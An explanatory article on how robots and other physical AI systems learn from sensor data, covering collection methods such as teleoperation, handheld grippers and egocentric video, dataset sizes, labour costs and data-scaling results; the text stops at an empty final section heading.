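# Sensor and Real-World Data as a Limit on AI: Scarcity, Regulation and Control

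## What is sensor data, and how does AI learn from it?

Sensor data is any record that a device makes of the physical world, such as images from a camera, distances from a laser scanner, the force on a robot's wrist or the temperature of a flask. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that drive cars, handle objects, read medical scans or map farmland from orbit learn from such records, much as chatbots learn from text. People had been filling the internet with text for decades before anyone trained a large language model on it, but almost nobody had a reason to record the joint angles and finger pressures involved in washing a pan. Robot developers therefore have to make much of their training data themselves. Some researchers expect this shortage to slow AI down, while others think it is already easing.

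The shortage is worst for embodied data, which is sensor data that also records what a body, human or robot, did and what happened next. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) illustrates the difference with a drawer. A picture may be enough for a model to learn to recognise a drawer, but to learn to open one it also needs the commands sent to the arm, the moment of contact and the resulting motion.

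### Learning by prediction

Language models and robot models learn in basically the same way. They predict something that the training record already contains, and software corrects them according to the size of the error. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the line "Mary had a little lamb" as an example. The model receives the word "Mary" and assigns a probability to each word that might follow. The training software takes the probability assigned to the actual next word, "had", and converts it into a number called the loss, which is high when that probability is low. It then adjusts the parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its output, so that "had" becomes more probable. Next the model receives "Mary had", and the process repeats. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer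 is the next word. Potter (2026) points out in *How to Train Your Robot* that developers can also get many training examples from one passage by cutting it at different places.

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot remotely while the system records its sensors and movements. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which a person moves two small "leader" arms by hand and two larger "follower" arms copy the motion. Fifty times a second, the system stores the images from four webcams and the joint positions of both the leaders and the followers.

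During training, the model receives the images and the followers' joint positions from one moment and predicts the joint positions for the next several steps. The software compares these predictions with the positions to which the operator moved the leaders, and squares each difference so that large misses count for more. If the operator bent an elbow joint to 42 degrees and the model predicted 45, that joint adds 3² = 9 to the total error. The software then adjusts the parameters to reduce the total, as it did for "had".

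Copying an expert's recorded behaviour in this way is called behavioural cloning, a type of imitation learning. The record of the movement made at each moment is called the action label. The model learns to predict this label, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. Much of the trouble with robot data arises because ordinary records of the world do not include action labels.

An action label can differ from the visible movement. Zhao and colleagues used the leaders' positions as labels because the followers' positions alone would record where the fingers were but not how firmly they gripped. When a follower's gripper closes on a battery, it stops at the surface, but the operator can keep squeezing the leader. The gap between the two positions determines how hard the motor pushes.

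Errors can also compound when a model learns by imitation. A small error in one predicted movement can put the arm somewhere the operator never took it. The recordings hold no example of what to do there, so the next error is likely to be larger. Zhao and colleagues reduced this compounding by having the model predict a sequence of movements at a time, which gives it fewer chances to drift. Their method clearly outperformed earlier imitation algorithms. Recordings of mistakes and recoveries would also help, but *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists these among the signals that remain scarce.

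The training method has stayed much the same since. Many developers now train one large model, called a robot foundation model, on many tasks and often many robots, then adapt it to a particular job. A common design is the vision-language-action model. *FoveaVLA* (2026) defines it as a model that takes in camera images, the robot's state and a written instruction, and outputs a short sequence of future actions, of which the controller may execute only the first few before the model computes a new sequence. Developers usually start from a model already trained on images and text, and add a component that generates actions. The training objective in *From Pixels to Tokens* (2026) is again to minimise the error between predicted and recorded actions.

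### One second of a recorded task

*FineART* (Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings of a two-armed robot. Four cameras, one above the table, one at a low angle and one on each wrist, each take 30 pictures a second. The control loop runs 50 times a second, and the system logs the state of the joints 300 times a second. Fourteen numbers describe both arms at any instant, including the state of each gripper. Afterwards, annotators who had no part in operating the robot divide the recording into subtasks and describe each one in their own words. The median subtask lasts 8.6 seconds, so one second of data usually falls under a single phrase, something like "pick up the plate".

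The FineART model uses only three of the four cameras and shrinks each picture to 224 by 224 pixels. It also takes in the fourteen numbers and the text of the task or subtask, and it returns a phrase for the next subtask together with 50 future actions of fourteen numbers each. The phrases are laborious to produce, but training on them raised the model's success rate from 32% to 100% on instructions that depend on where an object is.

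Richer recordings also include force and touch. A force sensor at the wrist measures the net push and twist on the whole hand. A touch sensor covering a patch of fingertip detects where contact occurs, how the pressure is spread and when an object starts to slip. In *TacClaw-Infinity*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used fingertip sensors that take up to 120 readings a second. They argue that cameras are a poor substitute for these sensors, particularly when the fingers hide the point of contact. Most large robot datasets still centre on vision. Ye and colleagues say that sound can also give clues about collisions and friction.

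The timing of sensor data affects what a model learns. Some force sensors take thousands of readings a second, while a camera recording 30 frames a second takes a picture only every 33 milliseconds. *Physical AI* warns that cutting the force data down to the video's frame rate can hide the peak of a collision or a brief slip. The model may also learn the wrong connection if an image is paired with a command that the robot received before the camera took the picture. A common storage format, described in Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation*, therefore keeps a timestamp with each frame, alongside the robot's state, the action and the camera images.

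Action labels are also specific to the robot they were recorded on. When a group of laboratories pooled their recordings as Open X-Embodiment, they converted the actions into a shared list of seven numbers for the motion of the robot's hand. But depending on the robot, the numbers could represent a position to reach, a step from the current position or a speed, so the same seven numbers could produce different motions on different robots.

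### What online video leaves out

The internet holds an enormous amount of footage of people doing physical work. *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video* (McCarthy, Tan and colleagues, 2024) explains why this footage cannot simply replace robot recordings. A cooking video shows a hand turning the lid of a jar, but it lacks the joint angles, the grip force, the distance to the jar and the action label. It also does not mark when the task begins or ends, or whether it went well. A model cannot always tell from the images which changes the person caused and which would have happened anyway.

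Adding the labels later is difficult. McCarthy and colleagues consider it generally infeasible to attach robot actions to existing internet video, because the movements in it are too varied to correspond to the commands of any one robot. Software can estimate the path of a wrist or the pose of a hand. The Shanghai team call such estimates action proxies, since someone still has to translate them into motions that a given robot can make. 조 (2026), in *피지컬 AI 학습비 낮출 '1인칭 영상' 가공 경쟁 본격화*, a report for the South Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*, describes local firms competing to extract action information from egocentric video. People film this kind of video from their own viewpoint while they do a task, usually with a head-mounted camera.

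Other researchers skip the reconstruction. The model in *FloMo* (2026) predicts the robot's actions together with how every visible point in a scene will move in three dimensions. *Ego Guidance* (2026) trains one model to predict both actions and what comes into view next, to test whether egocentric video can improve a robot's behaviour without recovering actions from it. Another approach has a model learn its own code for what changed between two frames, although such codes may capture visual detail that is useless for control.

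Developers still need labelled recordings. McCarthy and colleagues expect robots to learn individual actions, such as grasps and pushes, from robot data, and to learn from video how to order those actions in a longer task. If they are right, unlabelled video would let developers do more with a limited set of labelled recordings, though experiments will have to show how much more.

### Four families of sensor data

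Robot arms are only one user of sensor data, and the shortage looks different elsewhere. It helps to sort the field into four families.

Manipulation data records hands, tools and grippers acting on objects. Developers use it to train robots for housework, factory assembly and similar jobs. All the data described so far is manipulation data.

Driving data comes from vehicles' cameras, radar and laser scanners. It trains self-driving systems, which, according to CSET, learn from situations the car might encounter on the road. It has a large advantage over manipulation data because a car can log its steering, accelerator and brakes while a person drives it, so an ordinary commute can produce action labels as a by-product. People doing manual tasks such as washing dishes don't use an interface that logs their finger movements.

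Earth observation data consists of images and radar measurements of the ground, the sea and the atmosphere, mostly from satellites. Developers use it to train models that classify land, estimate harvests, map floods, find ships or forecast the weather.

Laboratory and medical measurements include scans, spectra, temperatures and pressures. CSET gives the example of a model that learns to detect tumours from X-ray images, some with tumours and some without. In an automated laboratory, a model may have to judge from a camera whether a liquid has reached the right level or a solid has begun to form, and reflections and foam make this harder. The Shanghai team proposes that each reading keep its unit, the time it was taken and the identity of its sample, because a temperature can't be interpreted without them.

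Models in the Earth observation and laboratory families mostly interpret the world rather than move through it, so they have little need for action labels. They instead need correct answers to learn from, such as a radiologist's diagnosis, a ground survey of the field a satellite photographed, or, for a forecast, the weather that followed. These can be expensive too. But AI may be short of "real-world data" about kitchens and not about clouds, so whether a claim of shortage is true depends on which family it refers to.

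### Bottlenecks and kinds of scarcity

People usually attribute progress in AI to data, compute and algorithms. Compute is the hardware and processing that developers use to train and run a model. Algorithms are the methods by which a model learns, and they can improve without more data or compute. For example, Zhao and colleagues got more out of the same kind of demonstrations by predicting sequences of movements. Potter traces recent advances largely to scale, meaning bigger models, bigger datasets and more compute to train them.

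A bottleneck is the input whose increase would raise capability most. The increases have to be comparable, so one might ask what a developer would gain by spending the same sum on chips, recordings or research into better methods. An input can be scarce and expensive without being the bottleneck. The bottleneck also depends on the capability, since more recordings of laundry being folded would do little for a model that proves theorems, and it changes over time, because once one input is no longer the main limit, another becomes it.

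McCarthy and colleagues argue that data is the bottleneck in robotics. They say it might remain so because robots that cannot do much collect data ineffectively and sometimes dangerously, and cannot become more capable without that data. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and testing it requires scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from the amount of data, model size or computation.

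Sensor data can be scarce because nobody has recorded it or because it is in private hands. For example, there is no archive of how hard the world's cooks press with their fingers, so someone would have to measure it. Other data exists but is privately held. Shao (2026), in *In the Race for Robot Training Data*, reports for *Fortune* on Memories.ai, a startup that has gig workers film themselves doing physical tasks and says its customers include three frontier AI labs. Such footage may ease the shortage for its buyers without adding to what everyone else can use. Potter's claim that robotics has no stock of good training data to match the text on the internet is therefore limited to public data, since outsiders cannot easily see how much companies hold.

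Other data exists, often in public, but lacks action labels. Most online video falls into this category. So does much egocentric footage, because, as *Ego Guidance* explains, precise annotation of actions is expensive. More cameras would not fix this kind of scarcity, but a better algorithm might, by making existing footage usable. The categories can overlap, since a company's private archive may consist of unlabelled video, which would still lack labels after someone bought access to it.

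## How is robot data collected, and how much exists?

Developers collect robot data in four main ways: people steer robots remotely, people carry robot-like grippers, people wear cameras while working, and robots and cars already in use record what they do. Recording without a robot is much cheaper, but turning the recording into something a robot can imitate takes more work.

### Teleoperation

A teleoperation station needs a robot, a control device such as a pair of leader arms, several cameras and a computer that synchronizes their data. The operator sets out the objects, performs the task through the robot, puts the objects back and starts again. Afterwards, staff cut idle stretches, discard bad attempts and describe the rest in words.

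The main advantage of teleoperation, Potter explains, is that the recording comes from the robot that will learn from it, so it contains only movements that robot can make. Nobody has to convert the movements of a human hand into those of a mechanical one. Teleoperation therefore remains common, and some companies and governments fill halls with operators.

Recording this way is expensive because every hour ties up both a person and a robot. 高 (2026), in *给人形机器人当老师，撑起一个百亿市场*, a report on China's robot-data trade, puts the price of one humanoid robot at several hundred thousand yuan, or at least tens of thousands of dollars. The developer also needs floor space, maintenance staff and calibration equipment. In total, a data-collection line of this kind costs dozens of times as much as equipping people with cameras. A developer that switches to a different robot may have to record nearly everything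 again, because the new robot's reach and hardware are different.

Collecting robot data can be slow. For DROID, a dataset that a group of universities released in 2024, fifty people on three continents took a year to collect 350 hours, an average of seven hours each. They moved their robots between hundreds of scenes. A full-time operator at a fixed station would record far more, but would still spend part of each shift resetting objects.

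Potter believes that only a fraction of teleoperated data is useful for training. Operators often cannot feel what the robot touches, so they handle objects clumsily, which does the most harm to recordings of delicate work. An engineer whom 高 interviewed warns that a timing mismatch of milliseconds between sensors can also greatly reduce a recording's value.

Variety is a problem too. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a paper from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes teleoperated data as highly redundant and concentrated mostly on a narrow range of tasks and places. This is to be expected, since someone has to transport the robot to each new place.

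### Handheld grippers

A handheld gripper solves the transport problem because it has a robot's fingers without the rest of the robot. In the best-known design, the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), a person holds the gripper by a handle and squeezes a trigger to close its two fingers, while a camera mounted just behind them films the scene. Software works out the gripper's path through the room from how the picture shifts, and also records how far the fingers are open. The gripper's position, orientation and opening at each moment form an action label.

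If a developer then mounts a similar gripper and camera on a robot's wrist, the camera captures roughly the same view as in the recordings. The model predicts where the gripper should go next, and the robot's controller works out which joints to move to get it there.

Xiaomi used such devices, together with egocentric cameras, to gather over 100,000 hours of recordings in homes, shops, offices, factories and outdoor spaces. It collected about 7,200 hours with its own robots. The parts of a UMI gripper cost a few hundred dollars, and a collector can carry the device into a home kitchen.

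Describing recordings in words at this scale is a large job in itself. Xiaomi cut them into segments of equal length and used a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and produces text, to describe how the grippers and objects changed in each one. Processing all 100,000 hours took about two weeks. People labeled a smaller set of about 1,000 hours with the kind of instructions a user would give a robot.

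The recordings still need adapting. In pooled robot datasets such as Open X-Embodiment, the same numbers had represented different motions. Xiaomi avoided this by expressing each movement relative to the gripper's current position and giving every device the same definition of "forward". It then trained the model further on about 10,000 hours of data, mostly from real robots, so that the model learned to control actual robot arms.

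A basic handheld gripper has no force sensor, so when a person feels a jar lid resist and pushes harder, the recording shows only that the gripper moved. The recording also doesn't show whether a robot could have made the same movement. A person can lean over a table or twist a shoulder to reach behind a tap, but a robot arm bolted to a stand may run out of reach or lock a joint. A two-fingered gripper also captures little of what a five-fingered hand can do.

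Companies seldom publish how much data one person collects in a day with a gripper or similar device, but company totals give some idea of the pace. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, a November 2025 post by the American robotics company Generalist, reports 270,000 hours of manipulation recordings, with more than 10,000 hours added each week. The company placed thousands of devices in homes, warehouses and other workplaces. It had to build its own upload machines and lay dedicated internet lines to move dozens of petabytes of data.

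That post called the collection effort "robot data operations". But in April 2026, Generalist said that the base versions of GEN-0 and its successor GEN-1 had used no robot data. The recordings came from low-cost devices that people wore while doing ordinary activities. The company prefers these devices to teleoperation partly because people wearing them work at a natural speed. Teleoperators produce slower, less fluid movements because they have to cope with delay, a poor view and no sense of force. Generalist then adapts the model to a particular robot and task with about one hour of robot data.

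### Egocentric video with hand tracking

The cheapest method also removes the gripper. People wear a camera while they do their usual work with their own hands. 高 describes how one small collection company fills an order. The customer specifies the type of place, the equipment, the region and the number of hours. The company finds a shop, factory or household, trains the workers to keep their hands in view, and records them. It then uploads the footage from the memory cards and passes it to a partner for cleaning and labelling.

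Software then has to recover the movements. *EgoScale*, described in detail in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), estimated the position of 21 points on the hand in 20,854 hours of video. For each frame, it then calculated how a robot hand with 22 movable joints would have to bend to match the pose, a conversion called retargeting. Other developers use a simpler representation of the hand. The format in *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), which uses 50,000 hours of egocentric video, has three numbers for the position of the hand or gripper, four for its orientation and one for how far it is open. This suits a two-fingered gripper but discards the movements of individual fingers.

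What an hour of video contains varies greatly with the equipment. Build AI's *Egocentric-100K* consists of 100,405 hours of manual labour, filmed without sound by a single head-mounted fisheye camera at 456 by 256 pixels. The average worker contributed about seven hours, which implies about 14,000 people. *Xperience-10M* has a tenth as many hours, but each includes six video streams, sound, depth measurements and motion capture of the hands and whole body. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) describes its footage of skilled work as "action-free", meaning it has no action labels. Developers can still use it to teach a model what work looks like before training the model on a smaller set of robot recordings.

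Hand tracking also has limited accuracy. The wearable kit in *World In Your Hands* (2025) tracks motion to within centimetres without cameras in the room. This is enough to record someone stacking boxes in a supermarket, but plugging in a cable requires millimetre accuracy.

According to 高, low-cost setups use an action camera or a phone strapped to the head. A rig with six cameras costs 3,000 to 8,000 yuan, or roughly $450 to $1,200. One full-time collector in a large Chinese city earns about 250 yuan a day and must deliver at least three hours of valid data or lose part of the pay. That is about $12 in wages per valid hour. In Africa and Latin America, production-line workers who record their shifts receive about $1.50 an hour.

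The share of usable footage matters as much as the wage. 高 reports that customers can generally use less than 30% of crowdsourced recordings because hands drift out of the picture, people stage scenes, and movements are sloppy. One Chinese company raised its share to about 80% by placing its own staff on site and checking each recording at three stages. At $1.50 an hour, a usable hour costs $5 in wages if 30% of the footage is usable, and less than $2 if 80% is. Checking adds to the cost, but the savings may well cover it.

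A collection company told 高 that 93% to 95% of the footage from even its cheapest cameras was valid, far above the 30% figure. The company was probably counting footage in which the hands stay visible, while 30% is the share customers can use. Customers largely decide what "valid" means, so a quoted number of hours is hard to interpret without knowing who checked the footage.

Data with good images can also train a robot to do the wrong thing. A manager in 高's report recalls collectors who habitually blew on a cup of tea before lifting it. The model learned the pause as part of picking up a cup, so the robot paused before lifting any cup, even an empty one.

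Hand tracking does not restore the missing force and touch data, and it does not show the limits of any particular robot's motors, as O’Shei (2026) notes in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*. Developers fill some of this gap with a small amount of data better matched to the robot. *EgoScale* added about 50 hours from people wearing gloves, wrist trackers and cameras placed as they would be on the robot, and about four hours from the robot itself. Those 54 hours are about 0.25% of the total.

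Many companies now combine the methods. 高 describes large Chinese developers using about 80% cheap human recordings for general training and 20% precise robot recordings for the final job. The chip company NVIDIA designed an earlier robot model using a "data pyramid", with web and human video at the base, synthetic data in the middle and robot data at the top. NVIDIA (2026) went further, introducing a later model with the premise that "human data is the most scalable source of robot intelligence".

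### Robots and cars at work

Robots can collect data while doing commercial work. In *How to Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, recommends that companies combine AI with conventional engineering to build robots that do one job well enough to sell. Each robot then logs what its cameras saw, what it did and whether it worked. The company retrains its model on the logs, so the robots improve, more customers buy them and the company collects more data. Goldberg calls this cycle a "data flywheel".

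The customer in effect pays for the recording, and the robot can collect data for as long as it works, with nobody steering it. Its logs contain its own commands, which provide action labels that fit the machine exactly. They also contain real failures, which Ye and colleagues list among the scarcest kinds of robot data. The logs include force or touch only if the customer paid for sensors that measure them.

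Deployed robots only record work that somebody already trusts them to do. Ten thousand parcel-sorting robots would produce a lot of data about handling parcels but none about changing a bed. Robots can also practise on their own, as Potter notes, but then the company must again pay for their time.

Cars avoid much of this difficulty because ordinary driving already produces action labels, although it provides no data on handling objects. A fleet of a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would generate a million hours of labelled recordings every day. Developers cannot upload and store all of that, and most minutes on a motorway are alike, so they keep only a selection. In March 2025, NVIDIA planned to release 20-second traffic clips from over 1,000 American cities and several European countries, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s Physical AI Dataset Aims to Boost Robot and AV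 Model Training*. Carmakers rarely publish what share of their recordings they keep or what an hour costs them.

### The 100,000-year data gap

In 2025, Goldberg argued in the journal *Science Robotics* that robots face a "100,000-year data gap" compared with chatbots. He estimated that a person would need on the order of 100,000 years to take in the words and images used to train a large vision-language model.

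An adult reads English at roughly 240 words a minute, so someone who read day and night for 100,000 years, or about 52.6 billion minutes, would read about 12.6 trillion words. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, so the total is about 17 trillion tokens.

Goldberg's estimate is the right order of magnitude and, if anything, now somewhat low. Potter puts the training sets of the biggest current models at tens of trillions of tokens, and a person would need nearly 180,000 years to read 30 trillion tokens nonstop. Goldberg's estimate also assumes nonstop reading. At eight hours a day, the text it covers would take 300,000 years.

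Language-model developers started with many times more text than they needed for any of these models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that there were around 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text, and Potter was still relying on that figure in October 2026. Reading it all at the same speed would take about 1.8 million years.

### The largest collections

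The amount of robot data has nevertheless grown very quickly. The table lists some of the main collections and gives each total in years of continuous recording as well.

| Date | Collection | Size | Years, nonstop | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Open X-Embodiment | over 1 million robot recordings | – | pooled data from 22 types of robot |
| March 2024 | DROID | 350 hours | 0.04 | teleoperated robot arms |
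| November 2025 | Generalist, GEN-0 | 270,000 hours | 31 | people wearing recording devices |
| April 2026 | Generalist, GEN-1 | over 500,000 hours | 57 | people wearing recording devices |
| May 2026 | HumanNet | 1,000,000 hours | 114 | first- and third-person video, largely from the web |
| July 2026 | *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | over 100,000 hours | 11 | handheld grippers and egocentric cameras |
| October 2026 | NVIDIA's Human-1M | 1,000,000 hours, of which 100,000 open | 114 | egocentric video with head and hand tracking |
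| November 2026 | *Open-HumanWAM* | 50,000 hours | 6 | egocentric video with hand movements |

DROID was a large robot dataset when it appeared. Two years later, Generalist had over 1,400 times as many hours of data, although almost all the growth since then has come from recording people instead of robots.

The two collections with a million hours each are quite different. *HumanNet* (Deng and Zhou, 2026) gathered most of its footage from video sites, using search terms and automated downloads, then added existing datasets and some of its own recordings. Software removed duplicates, blurry footage and clips without meaningful activity. It then estimated hand and body poses and fitted them to a standard humanoid skeleton. A clip counts as "robot-ready" only if the fit is off by less than 15 millimetres and over 60% of the frames are valid. The million hours therefore show human activity,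 and a robot can readily imitate only part of it.

NVIDIA recorded Human-1M with special equipment. 凤凰网's *英伟达扩展机器人平台，人形机器人参考平台计划明年初推出* (2026), a Chinese news report on the October launch, describes three synchronised camera views and three-dimensional hand tracking. Docca's *Practice Makes Precise* (2026), a post on NVIDIA's blog, mentions 100,000 hours of openly available egocentric data, which the company used to train its GR00T 2 robot model. O’Shei, citing an NVIDIA announcement on social media, puts the total at one million hours and says the other 900,000 will not be made public. 凤凰网 reports that partners in NVIDIA's Cosmos Coalition can get the full set.

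Private companies sell more data. The startup Human Archive offers a free sample, *500hr-samples*, and advertises a larger collection that grows by over 2,000 hours a week. Nobody outside these companies can calculate a world total, because private collections may overlap and each company counts hours differently.

### Comparing hours of video with years of reading

Comparing the hours in the table with Goldberg's 100,000 years mixes two units, because the table records how long a camera was running and Goldberg's figure is how long a person would take to read some text. The comparison makes even the largest collections, at a million hours (114 years), look about 876 times too small.

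The gap disappears when the same data is counted in tokens. An hour of reading at 240 words a minute covers about 19,000 tokens. An hour of video at 30 pictures a second contains 108,000 pictures. Vision models commonly divide a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 patches and treat each patch as a token, so a million hours of video from a single camera comes to about 28 trillion tokens. Goldberg's 100,000 years of text comes to 17 trillion.

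This second comparison is no fairer than the first, because two pictures taken a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical, so most of those 28 trillion tokens repeat what came just before. Keeping one picture a second would reduce the total to less than a trillion and still show which steps a cook takes, but it might miss the moment when the knife slips. Text has far less of this repetition because writers leave out most of what happened. "Fry the onions until soft" covers ten minutes of cooking in five words, but it doesn't describe how the cook's hand moved.

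Hours of data also differ in ways that no conversion can correct. An hour of someone folding the same shirt forty times is less useful than an hour of forty different chores. Generalist found in its own experiments that the quality and diversity of data mattered more than volume. The contents of an hour vary too. *Xperience-10M* includes full-body motion, while *Egocentric-100K* has only low-resolution video without sound. The 100,000-year figure is useful for showing that robot data is scarce compared with text, but not for estimating how many hours are missing.

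### Is robotics still short of data?

In November 2025, Generalist claimed in a heading that "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". Two months earlier, Goldberg had said nearly the opposite in a talk about the 100,000-year gap.

By Goldberg's measure, Generalist is far from closing the gap, since recording 876 million hours at 10,000 hours a week would take almost 1,700 years. The company said its collection was accelerating, but its published totals imply a fairly steady pace, with at least 230,000 hours added in the five months to April 2026, or a little over 10,000 a week.

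With faster growth, robot data could go from one million hours to 876 million in about five years. That takes about ten doublings, and it assumes the rate Epoch AI found for language-model datasets, which had doubled roughly every six months since the early 2010s. The cost is also conceivable. At $5 to $12 in wages per usable hour, 876 million hours would cost between $4 billion and $11 billion, before equipment, checking and storage. The workforce is harder to imagine. If each collector delivered three usable hours on 250 days a year, the work would occupy nearly 1.2 million people for a year, and they would need enough different tasks to perform.

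But Goldberg's figure measures the data used to train language models, and robots may need more or less than that. CITRIS's *Robot butlers on the horizon?*, a University of California research centre's summary of his work, reports that researchers expect three-dimensional tasks to need much more data than a chatbot needs to become fluent. To pick up a glass, for example, a robot must judge exactly where it is, bring its fingertips to that spot and close them properly.

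The best evidence that robots may need less data comes from Generalist. It trained GEN-1 from scratch on about 57 years of recordings, and reports that the model performs several simple tasks very reliably. If those results hold up outside the company, a robot can learn to fold boxes with a tiny fraction of 100,000 years of data. The results are weaker evidence about general household work, and Generalist acknowledges that GEN-1 cannot do every task it has tried.

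Both sides have a commercial interest in this debate. Goldberg is chief scientist of Ambi Robotics and Jacobi Robotics, and his preferred remedy, commercial robots that collect data while doing paid work, favours such companies. Generalist offers its models to business partners and owns what it calls the world's largest robotics pretraining dataset, so it gains if customers believe that its data is sufficient and that rivals lack it.

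Generalist's claim is most convincing as a statement about supply, because the company has found a way to get thousands of new hours of data every week without buying a robot for each collector. More data could still help, and the company itself expects further gains from adding more physical experience. A private collection also doesn't help university laboratories. Other developers still reported a shortage months later. Deng and Zhou called embodied learning "still data-limited" in May 2026, and in July *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* described data as a bottleneck specific to robotics, even though Xiaomi had just collected 100,000 hours of it.

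## How much does more data improve robots?

Whether robotics is short of data depends partly on how much another thousand hours of data would improve robots. Developers estimate this by training copies of a model on different amounts of data, measuring each copy's error and fitting a curve to the results. If a simple formula fits closely, they can use it as a scaling law to forecast the error of a model trained on a larger dataset.

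### How a scaling law works

Generalist describes its results with this formula:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

D is the amount of pretraining data, which Generalist counts in recorded movement sequences. Pretraining is the broad training a model receives before developers adapt it to a particular job. L is the validation error, which is the adapted model's error when it predicts the movements in recordings that were not in its training data. D_c is the amount of data at which the formula gives an error of 1, and the exponent α sets how quickly the error falls as the data grows. Developers choose D_c and α to fit their measurements.

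Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.1. Doubling the data then multiplies the error by 2^−0.1, or about 0.93, a 7% reduction. Halving the error takes ten doublings, or 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the data. If α were 0.5, it would take four times the data. To halve its error, a company with 1,000 hours of recordings would need about a million hours if α were 0.1 and 4,000 if it were 0.5.

*Physical AI* sets out a fuller formula that language-model researchers often use. It has separate terms for data and model size, plus a floor below which the error cannot fall. The error on robot data should have a floor too, because people pick up the same cup in different ways and no model could predict every choice. Generalist's formula has no floor, so it implies that enough data would bring the error arbitrarily close to zero. It can therefore be a good description only over a limited range.

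### Error on recorded movements

To produce its curve, Generalist pretrained copies of its GEN-0 model on subsets of its data. It then trained each copy on recordings of 16 sets of tasks at once, including building with Lego and packing fast food. Different people had recorded the pretraining data and the task data, in different places, so a copy could not do well just because it had seen the same kitchen before. On all 16 sets, copies with more pretraining data made smaller errors.

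The model also had to be large enough to benefit from more data. A version with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving with further pretraining, while versions with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. A developer who had tested only the small version might have concluded that more data didn't help.

Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, measured a similar curve for egocentric video with hand tracking. They trained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours and fitted this equation:

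L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D

The natural logarithm, ln, rises by a fixed amount each time D doubles, so each doubling of the data lowers the error by the same amount. Researchers call this a log-linear law. The fit has an R² of 0.9983, where 1 would mean every point lay exactly on the line.

The paper defines D as a number of hours, but the equation would then give a negative error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for an average of squared differences. The numbers make sense if D is in thousands of hours, in which case the error fell from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000.

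Log-linear improvement gets expensive because each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the data by the same factor. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 hours lowered the error by about 0.002, and so did going from 10,000 to 20,000, which took ten times as many new hours. Zheng and colleagues report "no evidence of diminishing returns", which is true for each doubling, but each added hour reduces the error less. At $5 in wages per usable hour, the next doubling, to 40,000 hours, would cost $100,000. Five doublings later, the same gain would cost $3.2 million.

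*Motus2* (Bi, Zhou and colleagues, August 2026) found the same logarithmic relationship using stereo egocentric video, which is filmed through two lenses side by side and so contains clues about depth. Training on subsets of 2,000 to 20,000 hours gave L ≈ 0.101 − 0.005 ln D, this time with D in hours. Over that tenfold increase, the error fell by about 18%, while the *EgoScale* equation gives a fall of about 32%. The two groups used different footage and different measures of hand movement, so the gap does not show that stereo video is worse, only that a developer cannot assume the slope from one dataset will apply to another.

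### Error and success on real robots

Customers care whether the robot finishes the job, so several teams also tested their models on hardware. Zheng and colleagues used a two-handed robot on five difficult tasks, such as separating one card from a deck and transferring liquid with a syringe. They gave partial credit for unfinished tasks. When the task was to move fruit with tongs, for example, just picking up the tongs scored 0.4.

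*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* pretrained versions of a 5-billion-parameter model on 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100% of about 20,000 hours of handheld-gripper recordings. After further training on robot data, each version had to put away shoes, pack a bag, organise a table and tidy a sofa in places it had never seen. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used up to a million demonstrations from one type of robot made by the Chinese company AgiBot. Its test tasks were wiping a table, folding shorts, pouring water and making a sandwich.

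The most recent test is in *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (December 2026). Ma, Wang and colleagues increased the egocentric data in four equal steps, from none to 7,831 hours, and kept the robot data, the simulated data and the number of training steps the same.

| Study | Measure | Without this data | Smallest amount | Largest amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | average score, 0 to 1 | – | 0.30 (1,000 hours) | 0.71 (20,000 hours) |
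| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | success rate | 26% | 53% (2,500 hours) | 75% (20,000 hours) |
| Shi and colleagues | average score, 0 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.47 (100,000 demonstrations) | 0.58 (1 million demonstrations) |
| Ma and colleagues | success rate | 50% | – | 65% (7,831 hours) |

More data helped in every study, and the early data helped most. Xiaomi's first 2,500 hours added 27 percentage points, and the next 17,500 added 22. Only six of those 22 points came from the final doubling, from 10,000 to 20,000 hours. In the AgiBot experiment, the score rose by 0.19 with the first 100,000 demonstrations, reached 0.53 at 250,000, and gained only another 0.05 from the last 750,000.

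Some of these differences are small enough to be partly luck. Ma and colleagues gave each model 20 attempts at each of four tasks, so the rise in success rate from 50% to 65% was a rise from 40 to 52 successes out of 80. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. The number of successes rose at each of the four steps, but by an average of only three, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. A score for partial progress rose more clearly, from 69% to 87.5%.

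In the same study, most of the gain from egocentric video came from action labels. Adding the video without labels produced two more successes out of 80. Labelling the arm movements added three more, and labelling the finger movements added another seven. Labelled and unlabelled video therefore need separate scaling curves, even when the footage is identical.

Generalist tested its robots in blind comparisons, so evaluators could not favour the model they expected to win. Pretraining on more data raised the success rate, even when each model then received only 5.6 hours of recordings of the tasks themselves. More task recordings also helped. The best models used all the pretraining data and all of the more than 550 hours of task recordings, and reached a 99% success rate in some cases.

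### Why lower error may not mean a better robot

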